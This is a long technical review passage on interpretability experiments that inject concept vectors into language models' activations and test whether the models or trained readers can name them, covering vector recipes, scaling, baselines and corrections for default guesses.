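A model may need only the first token of a name like "black hole" to produce the rest. That would weaken the appeal of using concepts with longer names in naming tests, which is that no single token reveals the whole name. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) used prompts that implied such a concept without naming it, and found that the first token of its name often ranked high in the J-lens reading. When they gave the models the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the name correctly in 89.9% of cases.

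In a naming test, the model wouldn't have that prompt, so a push towards "black" could also end in "black coffee". Pairs of concepts that share a first token would make a good control, because the model would need more than the first token to tell them apart.

The researchers also built a vector for the whole concept by asking the model to remember the concept, following that request with the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and recording activations from that sentence. They subtracted the usual activation at each position and took a weighted average. This is similar to the word-prompt recipe, except that the activations come from text that gives the model no reason to output the concept's name. Adding the J-lens vectors for "black" and "hole" wouldn't work, because the sum is the same for "hole black".

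A test of these vectors used 500 single-token words, each split into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". It compared each resulting vector with the J-lens vectors for all 500 whole words. Across five models, the right word ranked first in 98.0–99.8% of cases, compared with 29.0–58.2% when using only the first piece and 23.4–66.8% when averaging the two pieces.

This result is very good for representing concepts but discouraging for keeping the word out, because the vector points towards the whole-word token even though that token never appeared in the prompt. The method makes this somewhat more likely, since the researchers chose the weights in the average by how well they reproduced J-lens vectors for other words. Still, the result shows that an unusual spelling or a neutral recording position doesn't guarantee that the word stays out of the vector.

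#### Projecting out the word

The most direct approach is to subtract the word's direction from the finished vector. If w is that direction, with length 1, the new vector is

v′ = v − (v · w)w

The result is perpendicular to w, so it no longer favours the word along that direction. The difficulty is that the concept and the word may overlap. Suppose the concept direction has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the word direction. With the word as the first axis, the concept is (0.6, 0.8), and projection leaves (0, 0.8). This removes 0.6², or 36%, of the squared length. The cosine between what remains and the original concept is

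(0.8 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.8

The projection has therefore removed some of the meaning along with the word. If the model then names fewer concepts, the cause may be the loss of the leaked token or the loss of some of the concept's meaning. The new vector is also 20% shorter, so the experimenter should multiply it by 1.25 to restore its length before injecting it. A useful control is to project out another direction that has the same cosine with the vector but doesn't belong to the concept's name. The results would point to leakage only if the model named fewer concepts after losing the word's direction than after losing the control direction.

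The experimenter also has to choose w. The unembedding vector captures an immediate push to say the word, and the J-lens vector captures the average push through the later layers. Both may miss a trace left by the word appearing in the prompt. Other spellings, plurals and translations add more directions to remove, and removing them all takes out more of the meaning.

An inaccurate estimate causes the opposite problem. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one, projecting it out leaves √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44%, of the word component's length. The outside reviewer expects such errors because J-lens vectors are noisy averages, and warns that projecting out a J-lens vector will remove only a fraction of the concept.

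Later layers may rebuild the word from what remains of the vector. In a naming test this is the most interesting outcome, because the model would have got from the meaning to the name, though it would be a failure for someone trying to suppress the word. Sonnet 4.5 rarely named the word from what remained of its word-prompt vectors after 16 J-lens directions were removed. However, removing that many directions probably took away much of the meaning too, so this result doesn't show what would happen after removing "bread" alone.

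#### Asking after the injection has stopped

The two-message test that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran limits how the vector can influence the answer but does not change the vector itself, so a stored trace of the word could still help the model pick the right entry from the shuffled list.

### What a reader has to beat

None of these precautions is complete, so naming scores need a baseline that measures how much of the answer can be read directly from the vector. The logit lens is a good first choice because it only multiplies the vector by the model's fixed output matrix, with no training in describing activations and no reasoning about the question. If the lens ranks "bread" first, a reader's answer of "bread" isn't evidence that the reader can do more than the lens.

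The logit lens and the reader have to be compared vector by vector. Suppose the lens gets 50 of 100 concepts right and the reader gets 60. If the reader's 60 include all of the lens's 50, the reader has named only 10 of the 50 concepts that the lens missed, or 20%. That 20% is a better measure of reading than the overall 60%. The same synonyms should also count as correct for both, or the reader will appear better just because its marking is more lenient.

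In earlier layers, the J-lens is a useful second baseline. *J-Space* compares it with the logit lens on a small 34-layer Gemma model, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens listed "spiders" from layer 21, but "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. At layer 22, a reader that answered "spider" would beat the logit lens but not the J-lens. Only matching the J-lens is weaker evidence against a reader than only matching the logit lens, because the J-lens includes the average effect of the later layers, and some of that effect may be the conversion of meanings into words.

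#### Readers that recover the text

A test that uses a separate model trained to describe activations needs another baseline. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a model reports anything that isn't already available from the text given to the model whose activations it describes. They call information privileged if it can be obtained only from the internal states of the model being described.

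They tested two methods on simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a reader on questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained model's prompt. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and no activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

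| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average. The readers may have used the first model's knowledge, but these tests can't show that they did.

Li and colleagues then checked whether a reader could recover the text from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. With activations from every token, this method's average accuracy was 0.64, the same as LIT's. With the activation from a single token, the best version matched or beat Patchscopes on three of the six kinds of fact and did much worse on the others. Recovering the whole prompt from a concept vector should be harder, because a concept vector is closer to the single-token case and subtracting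 a baseline also removes some of the text. But for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", a reader needs to recover only one word.

The text-only baseline would score close to 100% on word-prompt vectors, because anyone who sees the prompt can name the concept. A correct name therefore can't demonstrate privileged information. For a vector made from indirect prompts, the equivalent baseline is to show another model both sets of prompts and ask how they differ. If that model answers "betrayal" as often as the reader does, the reader may only be summarising the text.

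In a final experiment, Li and colleagues gave the reader knowledge that the first model lacked, and the reader often answered from its own knowledge instead of reporting what the activations contained. Similarly, in a naming test, a reader that recovered only "oven" and "flour" could infer "bread" itself. The answer would be correct, but it would not show whether the first model had made the same inference.

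## Comparing the recipes: scale, and what the reader was trained on

Suppose a model names 60% of word-prompt vectors but only 40% of SAE features. Word prompts may make better concept vectors. They may also make longer ones, which change the model's activations more when injected. Or the reader may have been trained on vectors that resemble word-prompt vectors more than SAE features. A fair comparison has to rule out the last two explanations.

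### One strength setting, unequal pushes

An injection has length α‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of the concept vector, so a longer vector gives a larger injection at the same α. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used raw word-prompt vectors, which had an average length of 4,664 in Gemma 3 27B. At the study's usual α of 4, a typical injection was about 18,700 long. Many SAEs have decoder columns of length 1, which would give an injection of length 4 at the same α. If the model missed an injection that small, we would learn nothing about whether SAE features are hard to name.

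Smaller differences in length matter too. Rivera and Africa measured how often Gemma 2 9B, once trained to report injections, detected them at different strengths. It detected 0% at an α of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Now imagine two recipes that produce exactly the same direction for "bread", except that recipe B's vector is half as long:

| α | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0% |
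| 2 | 94% | 56% |

Recipe A looks far better at both settings, although the vectors differ only in length.

Vectors differ in length partly because they are averaged over different numbers of prompts, and averaging shrinks whatever is specific to each prompt. Suppose the part all prompts share has length 6, and each prompt also has a specific part of length 8, perpendicular to the shared part and to the other prompts' specific parts. One prompt then gives a vector of length √(36 + 64) = 10. Averaging sixteen prompts gives a vector of length √(36 + 64/16) ≈ 6.3, which is shorter only because it contains less noise.

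Vector lengths also vary within a recipe. The standard deviation in Gemma was 982, so a word whose vector is one standard deviation longer than average gets a push about 1.5 times as large as a word whose vector is one standard deviation shorter. That probably did little harm here, since a vector's length had little effect on whether Gemma detected it.

### Matching the lengths

The simplest fix is to scale every vector to length 1 before multiplying by α. *Can LLMs Introspect?* does this for every model except Gemma 3, where it keeps the raw vectors because the model's activations are so long. The study's α values for Gemma 3 therefore can't be compared with those for the other models.

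Scaling the vectors to unit length makes them equally long but doesn't account for the size of the activations they are added to. Rubin and colleagues also multiply each vector by the median length of the model's own activations at the chosen layer. An α of 1 then adds a vector as long as a typical token's activation, and an α of 4 adds one four times as long.

Activation oracles, the trained readers built by Karvonen and colleagues, match the length separately at each position:

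h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token in its prompt, and v is the vector it has to describe. If h has length 50, the rule adds a vector of length 50 whether v has length 5 or 500. When v is perpendicular to h, the result points halfway between them. The rule lets an oracle accept vectors from different sources without calibrating each source.

Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h with v, as an earlier design had done. During training, the activations at the placeholder tokens grew before the injection point, by a factor of 20 at the first layer and 100,000 at the second. Adding v to h instead fixed this. Their version for Claude Haiku 3.5 still uses replacement, with v scaled by a constant.

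Matching discards the vector's original length. If two sets of prompts barely differ, their difference is a very short vector made mostly of noise, and the oracle's rule scales it up to the same length as any other. The oracle may then confidently describe what is mostly noise. One check is to split a single set of prompts at random, subtract one half's average from the other's, and see whether the unscaled concept vector is longer than the result.

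Vectors of equal length can also contain different amounts of the concept. If we scale the two vectors from the earlier example to length 10, the shared part has length 6 in the single-prompt vector and about 9.5 in the sixteen-prompt one. The raw vectors, with the same α, would have pushed equally hard along the shared part. Matching lengths therefore favors recipes that produce cleaner vectors, which is reasonable if the comparison is meant to measure that.

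Equal lengths can also be unequally noticeable. Rivera and Africa model detection as a signal-to-noise problem:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 10 along one axis and 1 along another, an injection of length 5 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 along the first axis and 5 along the second. No scaling rule can make two recipes equal in every respect, so it is safer to test each at a range of strengths. To report each recipe's best result, the experimenter should choose the strength on one set of concepts and measure naming on another.

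### Two recipes, ten concepts

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (later retitled *Detecting the Disturbance*), used two of the recipes in one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and scaled every vector to length 1. Their "simple" dataset had five nouns from Lindsey's list: dust, satellites, trumpets, origami and illusions. For each noun, they subtracted the average activation for 100 baseline words from the noun's activation. Their "complex" dataset had Fibonacci numbers, recursion, betrayal, appreciation and shutdown. For these, they used a contrastive mean difference between 20 positive and 20 negative sentences, written by a language model from a few examples.

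Some of the sentences contain the concept word or a form of it. The positive set for betrayal includes "He betrayed my trust", and the one for recursion uses the word "recursion". For shutdown, the positive example "You are about to be shut down" is paired with the negative example "You are not about to be shut down", so the words "shut down" largely cancel, leaving something closer to the difference between a statement and its denial.

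The success rate on Lindsey's test was 20% at the best setting (layer 15, strength 9, activations averaged over all the prompt's tokens) and 3.3% across all settings. Hahami and colleagues averaged their results over the ten concepts and did not report the two datasets separately, so their paper doesn't show whether naming differed between the recipes.

Even a breakdown would not have shown whether the recipe made a difference. The 20% was the highest of 24 combinations of layer, strength and token position, and it could come from just two of the ten concepts. If the recipe made no difference, both would still come from the simple dataset two times in nine by chance. The recipe also varies with the kind of concept. If Llama had named "trumpets" and missed "betrayal", the reason could be the single noun, the contrastive sentences, or that trumpets are concrete. To separate these explanations,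 an experimenter would have to build both kinds of vector for both kinds of concept.

Hahami and colleagues also asked the model how strong the injection was, with four categories from weak to very strong. They report up to 70% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, but only in a single setting where the strength was always 9 and the right answer was always "moderate". A model that usually answered "moderate" would score well in that setting without sensing anything. Across all settings the success rate was 18.3%, though incoherent replies also counted as failures. The later version of the paper has a better test, in which the model compares two sentences and picks the one with the stronger injection. Llama did this far better than chance, but only when the injection was in an early layer.

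### A reader trained on word-prompt vectors

Rivera and Africa trained their readers on a single recipe. They fine-tuned seven models on word-prompt vectors for 500 concepts, at strengths from 0.5 to 16. Half of the injection examples paired a concept vector with an answer such as "I detect an injected thought about {concept}." In another quarter, the prompt suggested the wrong concept. The rest had a random vector or no injection. They then tested the models on 121 concepts that had not been in the training set:

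| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Naming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the models reported an injection on the control trials in this test. The model that was best at detecting injections was not the best at naming the concepts. Gemma named the concept in about 86% of the cases it detected, and Qwen 2.5 32B in about 75%.

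The test concepts were new, so the models can't have memorised which word went with which vector. They must have learned a more general way to turn a word-prompt vector into a word, though it might be fairly shallow. The study has no logit lens baseline, so we don't know how many of the 121 names could be read directly from the vectors.

Training also changed the models in other ways. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. These naming rates therefore show what a model can learn to do with such vectors, not what it does without this training.

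#### The same concepts, different calculations

Rivera and Africa next gave the trained Gemma 2 9B vectors calculated in other ways, all scaled to the average length of the word-prompt vectors. Some methods train a simple classifier to tell activations for the concept from baseline activations, and use its weights as the vector. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and ridge regression are of this kind. K-means sorts activations into two clusters and takes the difference between their centres. Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis and linear discriminant analysis look for directions based on how the activations vary. The cosine column shows how closely each method's vectors matched the word-prompt vectors the model had trained on:

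| Method | Detection | Cosine with the training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Word-prompt vector | 89% | 1.000 |
| Geometric median | 96% | 0.937 |
| K-means | 96% | 0.913 |
| Logistic regression | 91% | 0.856 |
| Support vector machine | 89% | 0.799 |
| Ridge regression | 64% | 0.699 |
| PCA | 1% | 0.287 |
| Independent component analysis | 3% | 0.287 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 9% | 0.241 |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.002 |

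The model detected vectors that resembled its training data and missed the rest. Rivera and Africa conclude that it had learned to recognise particular directions rather than disturbances in general.

The paper puts the dividing line at a cosine of 0.6, with detection rates of at least 67% above it and about 0% below it. Ridge regression is an exception, with a cosine of 0.699 and a detection rate of 64%, although the gap is within the six-point margin of error. No method had a cosine between 0.287 and 0.699, so the line could be almost anywhere in that range. Differences among the top five rows mean little, since elsewhere in the paper the detection rate for what appears to be the same model and recipe ranges from 84% to 95%.

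This test measures detection rather than naming, includes no SAE features, and varies the calculation much more than the prompts, so it doesn't compare the three main recipes. According to the appendix, the word-prompt vectors came from one prompt per concept, while the classifiers and the methods based on variation used 17. All 17 name the concept, from "Define {concept}." to "Imagine a world without {concept}." The test therefore can't show what happens when the word is missing from the prompts.

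The poor result for PCA may have more to do with those prompts than with PCA. A request for a definition and a request for a short story put the model in very different states, whatever the concept. If that difference is larger than the concept's own contribution, the first principal component will mostly represent the type of request. Standard PCA software makes this worse by first subtracting the average activation, which removes whatever the 17 activations share, including the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used PCA, but on contrastive pairs, and their vectors steered the model as intended.

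Direction and scale may be the same problem. If the detector responds only to the part of a vector that lies along a familiar direction, then PCA's cosine of 0.287 has the same effect as cutting the strength to 28.7%. The table doesn't specify α, but if it was 2, the effective strength would be about 1.4 for ridge regression and 0.6 for PCA. On the earlier strength curve, detection was 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, which roughly fits ridge's 64%. It was 0% at 0.5, which is close to PCA's 1%. If this explanation is right, the model would detect about half of the PCA vectors at an α of 3.5 and nearly all of them at 7, unless the rest of the vector disrupted its reply first.

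#### What the training changed

Rivera and Africa also compared Gemma's residual stream with and without the injection, layer by layer, for 18 new concepts. The differences initially pointed in various directions and gradually turned towards a shared one. Their cosine with that direction rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. A cosine of 0.75 means that about 56% of a difference's squared length lies along the shared direction, which leaves 44% that could help tell the concepts apart.

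A linear map plus a constant, fitted on 140 training concepts, predicted the final difference for new concepts with a cosine of 0.85. Adding this predicted difference at the last layer made the model about as likely to report an injection as the real injection did (0.503 versus 0.502). Adding the raw concept vector at the same layer had little more effect than adding noise (0.326 versus 0.309).

The model before training transformed injections in a similar way, and a map of the same kind predicted the results almost as well. But when the researchers added that map's predictions to the trained model, the model did not report an injection. Training seems to have changed an existing process so that it turns injections into a new direction that leads to "Yes". A vector from another recipe might carry a clear concept and still not be turned into that direction.

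### Readers trained on whole activations

Natural language autoencoders have a different mismatch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs to describe whole activations, but a contrastive or word-prompt vector is the difference between activations. Subtraction removes the part those activations share, and the reader was never trained on inputs without it.

A toy example with two axes shows the size of the problem. The first axis represents what all the model's activations share, and the second represents what is specific to bread. If the activation for bread is (9, 3) and the baseline is (9, 0), the concept vector is (0, 3). The reader's input has a fixed length, so the vector must be scaled up to about (0, 9.5). The reader's training inputs always had a 9 on the first axis, but the scaled vector has a 0 there and a value on the second axis about three times as large as before.

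The reader's output is also sensitive to the fixed length to which activations are scaled. The reader's prompt contains a special token, and the scaled activation replaces that token's embedding. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a length near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer in question, which is much longer than a typical embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the reader's early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can interpret it. An experimenter who used a different length for concept vectors would be changing both the kind of vector and its length.

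The baseline average could be added back before the vector is given to the reader. For a word-prompt vector, this recreates the activation for "Tell me about bread". The input would be familiar to the reader again, but it would also include everything the subtraction was meant to remove.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) applies Lindsey's test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers injected each concept vector while the model processed the message "Hi.", then gave two trained readers the whole resulting activation rather than the concept vector alone. One reader, which first reduces an activation to a few learned concepts, named the injected concepts better than the other reader or Llama itself. The recipe was the same for every reader, so the same vector can get quite different naming scores depending on which reader is used.

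#### Testing the readers on differences

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this mismatch directly. They used the released autoencoders for four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and started with word analogies. Man is to woman as king is to queen, so they computed

h(woman) + h(king) − h(man)

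and checked whether the reader's description contained "queen". They did this for 30,176 combinations of word pairs, including capitals, currencies and plurals. With activations taken at the words themselves, the descriptions contained the target 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

The target does not seem to come from one input word alone. In some analogies, the reader never mentioned the target when given the third word's activation (here, "king"), but mentioned it in 77–82% of descriptions of the combined vector. But it is easier to score well here than on a naming test, because a description can mention several words. At the same position, 45–78% of descriptions also contained the third word.

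These combined vectors are also closer to whole activations than to concept vectors. Two activations go in with a plus sign and one with a minus, so the part they all share survives:

shared + shared − shared = shared

The analogy result shows that the readers can handle arithmetic on activations, but not that they can handle a vector with the shared part missing.

The token position also had a large effect. At the last token before the reply, where the word-prompt recipe records its activations, the target appeared in 87% of descriptions for Llama-3.3-70B but only rarely for the other three models. A word-prompt vector could therefore fail with those three models because of where it was recorded, even if the subtraction did no harm.

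The second experiment used true differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took models that had been fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. They ran each model and its original on the same neutral prompts, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and gave the difference to the reader. For most of the fine-tuned models, the reader named the secret word from at least some token positions. It did best at positions before the user's message, where the activations don't depend on the prompt.

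The researchers say such differences are probably unlike anything in the reader's training data, because they lack the shared component. They therefore trained two of the readers further on a mixture of secret-word differences and analogies, then tested them on seven models with new secret words and pooled the results over all token positions. The share of descriptions that contained the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

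The Qwen reader mentioned the other models' secret words less than 2% of the time in most cases, so it had not simply begun to list more nouns. Part of the gain may still come from something other than familiarity with differences, because training gave the reader a bonus whenever its description contained the target word. This rewards naming a word over describing a theme. Consistent with this, the Qwen reader's descriptions became less likely to mention secrecy or hints. Training on the same differences without the bonus would show how much familiarity contributes by itself.

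#### How activation oracles cope

Activation oracles are also trained on whole activations, but Karvonen and colleagues gave them the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model, taken over the first ten tokens of a prompt. The fine-tuned models had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Another model read ten of the oracle's descriptions and guessed the subject of the fine-tuning, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. The average score was about 2, which means the guess had roughly the right topic. An existing method that needs tuning for each task scored about the same. Anthropic notes in a short account of the work that reading these differences requires the oracle to generalise well beyond its training.

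Blasi Núñez and colleagues repeated this kind of test on Qwen2.5-7B with both types of reader. The oracle averaged 3.18, the autoencoder 2.67, and an investigator that could only question the models 1.80. The autoencoder usually began its descriptions with genre and format, such as a blog article, and mentioned the topic only in passing. The model that read the descriptions then treated the genre as the main finding. The way a reader describes a concept can therefore lower its score even when the right concept is in the output.

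These differences come from two models reading the same text, whereas a concept vector comes from one model reading different texts. The results don't give a naming rate, but they make it plausible that oracles can read concept vectors, because both kinds of vector lack the shared component.

SAE features also differ from whole activations, in their case because each is a single learned direction. Training on features helped Karvonen's oracles describe them, and Meng and colleagues trained their verbalizer only on features. If SAE features score high with that verbalizer and low with an autoencoder, both results could be due to how each reader was trained.

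### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that tested one reader on the same concepts built with all three recipes. Three studies come closest. Hahami and colleagues used two recipes, but on different concepts. Rivera and Africa kept the concepts the same but measured only detection, with the concept word in every prompt. *AxBench* compared mean differences with SAE features for the same concepts, but it tested steering and the detection of concepts in text, not whether a model could name an injected concept.

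The missing experiment would need concepts that have a well-labelled SAE feature, since the other two recipes can be applied to any word. For each concept, the experimenter would build a word-prompt vector, a contrastive vector from prompts that never use the word, and a vector from the feature. They would scale all three to the same fraction of the stream's length and try several strengths. If naming rates are near 50%, reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take roughly 390 concepts per recipe, or fewer if the experimenter compares the recipes concept by concept.

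The first reader could be a model that hasn't been trained on this task. To measure the effect of training, the experimenter could also train three copies of that model, one on each recipe, and test every copy on vectors for new concepts made with all three recipes. If one recipe makes concepts easier to name, its vectors should do well even with the copies trained on the other two. If familiarity matters more, each copy should do best on vectors from the recipe it was trained on.

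## Which concepts are named easily, and which are guessed

Scores also depend heavily on the word list. With the same recipe, layer and strength, a model can detect one concept in every trial and another in none.

### Abstract nouns in Claude, garlic in Gemma

Lindsey compared five categories of 50 words each: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. In his main test, which used Claude Opus 4.1 at its best setting, the model did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but had some successes in every category. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, put its success rate for abstract nouns at more than twice the rate for concrete ones. If Lindsey tested each word once, a gap of, say, 40% against 20% would be a little over two standard errors, so the difference is probably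 real, but its size is uncertain.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma 3 27B on Lindsey's main list of 50 words and 450 others, with 100 trials per word. The model detected "garlic" every time, and "scorpions" and "thunderstorms" were also among its most detectable concepts. It never detected "irony", "karma" or "skepticism". But it also never detected "pillows", "silk" or "mirrors", so being concrete isn't enough. The researchers describe the most detectable concepts as concrete, distinctive and rich in sensory detail. The mean detection rate was 38.2% and the median was 30.0%:

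| Detection rate | Number of concepts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63 |
| Above 0% but below 90% | 382 |
| 90% or more | 55 |

Chance can't produce a spread this wide. If every concept had a true rate of 38.2%, the standard deviation over 100 trials would be about five percentage points, and nearly all the concepts would score between 28% and 48%. The prompt gives each trial a number, and the order of the concepts was also stable across trial numbers, with an average correlation of 0.88 between rankings.

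A researcher could therefore get almost any average detection rate from this model by changing the word list. Some studies select words deliberately. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, which asks models where an injection is, took its test concepts from the 300 with the highest accuracy in a calibration run, so its accuracy applies to words chosen because they worked well.

Naming success also varies between concepts. *Did I See It or Think It?* sampled five replies from Gemma 3 27B for each of 150 concrete nouns and found a success rate of 32.1%. The model named only 70 of the nouns at least once, compared with the roughly 128 expected if every noun had a 32.1% chance of being named in each reply.

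### Is it the model, the recipe or the concept?

The word lists explain more of the disagreement than the recipe does, since both studies built their vectors in the same way. Lindsey's concrete nouns are mostly everyday things such as boxes, ceilings and pencils, and include "mirrors", which Gemma never detected. His list leaves out garlic, scorpions and thunderstorms, as well as the abstract nouns irony, karma and skepticism. The two models could have the same results on every one of these words and still appear to do better on opposite categories.

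Which concepts are easy to name also depends on the model. Lederman and Mahowald used the same recipe and the same 821 words with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and for one control experiment they picked the ten concepts that each model detected most often. Qwen's included "effect", "statement" and "situation", and Llama's included "personality", "coincidence" and "forest". The two lists had no words in common. Some of this difference may be noise, since Llama had only 32 trials per word, spread over eight layers. Still, most words on each list are abstract, which is closer to Opus 4.1's pattern than to Gemma's. The axis from factual to uncertain content accounts for some of the preference in Gemma, but that finding comes from one model.

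A direct test would give all these models the same word lists. Thompson and colleagues came closer to this by choosing nouns for Gemma that resemble Lindsey's in abstractness, imageability and other measured properties, though they had such data for only 36 of his 150 nouns. Untrained Gemma named none of the test concepts at strength 1 with the injection limited to the prompt, so the experiment can't show which nouns the untrained model names more easily. After training, Gemma named 84.6% of the test concepts.

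### Naming once the model has detected something

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma also named its most detectable concepts more accurately. When it detected an injection, it gave the right name 46.9% of the time for rarely detected concepts and 66.1% of the time for those it detected in at least 90% of trials.

That difference is small compared with the difference in detection. Suppose the model detects one concept in 10% of trials and another in 95%. At these naming rates, it would detect and name the first in 4.7% of all trials and the second in about 63%. The second score is roughly 13 times the first. Detection contributes a factor of 9.5 and naming only 1.4, so the gap mostly reflects detection rather than how easy the concepts are to name.

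The two naming rates aren't strictly comparable, either. The rate based on detections includes a rarely detected concept only on the few trials where the injection had an unusually clear effect, and it leaves out the 63 concepts that were never detected. Forced naming includes those 63, some of which may still be readable. With "irony" injected, for example, Gemma denied detecting anything but compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke".

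### Why models say "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models notice an injection without knowing its content. On their account, a correct name appears only because the vector steers the reply towards the concept. They ran Lindsey's test at a range of layers and strengths. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials. The rates below leave out incoherent replies:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
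|---|---|---|
| Detection, worst to best layer | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Correct naming, worst to best layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| "Dog" as a share of wrong names | 6.0% | 5.0% |

Qwen's other wrong guesses were also more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. Llama's were too, and they were also more common words. Claude may guess in a similar way. When Lindsey injected nothing into a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, its most frequent false reports were "apple" and "elephant".

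Lederman and Mahowald reason that if models could read the content, even their wrong guesses would tend to be related to the injected concept. The scoring weakens this argument because they told their judge to be "VERY lenient" and accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood. The judge therefore counted related guesses as correct, and the guesses it marked wrong were bound to look unrelated. The high frequency of "apple" is still good evidence that Qwen often falls back on a default guess.

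Their other experiments don't depend on wrong guesses. In one, they replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the concept's name, such as "Bread." At layer 35, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. It isn't surprising that naming gained more, since the visible word supplies the answer, but the result shows that one ability can improve more than the other.

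In another experiment, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed. Qwen mentioned the concept much less often after injections at layers 50 to 90, but the rate did not drop significantly for layers 20 to 40. Continued steering therefore explains much of the naming after late injections. After early injections, the model's stored results for the prompt keep enough information for it to name the concept without continued steering.

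The timing of the guesses fits the idea that "apple" is a default answer. "Apple" and other wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct names appeared after about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and about 43 words with injection at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model writes "apple" early unless the steering is strong enough to prevent that. By the 43rd word, the model has also written a good deal of steered text and could be taking the name from it.

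Even detection may not be specific to injections. *Can LLMs Introspect?* added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported injections on these trials, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish injections from the prompt's influence. A model that named the concept correctly on such a trial would only be repeating what the prompt had suggested.

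### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a reader says "apple" on 20% of all trials, whatever the vector. If "apple" is one of the test concepts, it will score 20%, and that score shows nothing about reading. To find this out, the experimenter has to record every name the reader gives, including the wrong ones, and set them against the injected concepts. Here is an invented example with 100 trials per concept:

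| Injected | "Apple" | "Bread" | "Garlic" | Another name or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 20 | 2 | 1 | 77 |
| Bread | 20 | 12 | 1 | 67 |
| Garlic | 20 | 2 | 31 | 47 |

Each concept's score should be compared with how often the reader gives that name when something else has been injected:

corrected score = P(says c ∣ c injected) − P(says c ∣ another concept injected)

For apple this is 20% − 20%, or zero. For bread it is 12% − 2%, or 10 points, and for garlic 31% − 1%, or 30 points. The reader showed no sign of recognising apple, even though its raw rate was higher than bread's. The average over the three falls from 21% to about 13%.

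A baseline with nothing injected might miss this default. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, but Lederman and Mahowald found that in the injection prompt without an injection, the probability never rose above 0.014% at any layer. Qwen seems to default to "apple" only when there is both a question and a disturbance, as there is in trials with other concepts injected.

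Scoring the replies against shuffled labels doesn't reliably reveal a default guess. If a model says "apple" on 20% of trials regardless of what was injected, and there are 150 concepts, that guess matches a randomly assigned label on only 20%/150, or about 0.13%, of trials. *Did I See It or Think It?* found no matches with unrelated labels for Gemma. This is strong evidence that lucky matches don't explain Gemma's overall naming rate, but the rate for a single concept could still be inflated without anyone noticing. The same default would raise the average naming rate by only about 0.13 points across 150 concepts, but by up to four points across five.

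Questions about an injected concept's properties have the same problem. Thompson and colleagues asked Gemma whether each of six concepts was living or nonliving. The untrained model answered "living" for popes, husbands, drunkards, concrete, symbols and spears, so it was right half the time without telling any of them apart. The version trained to name concepts answered "living" for five and "Popes" for the sixth, despite an instruction not to name the concept.

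### What the judge accepts

Exact matching can be unfair even when the concept is a single word. When Lindsey injected "secrecy", Opus 4.1 described something related to "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", which is clearly the right idea but would score zero under exact matching.

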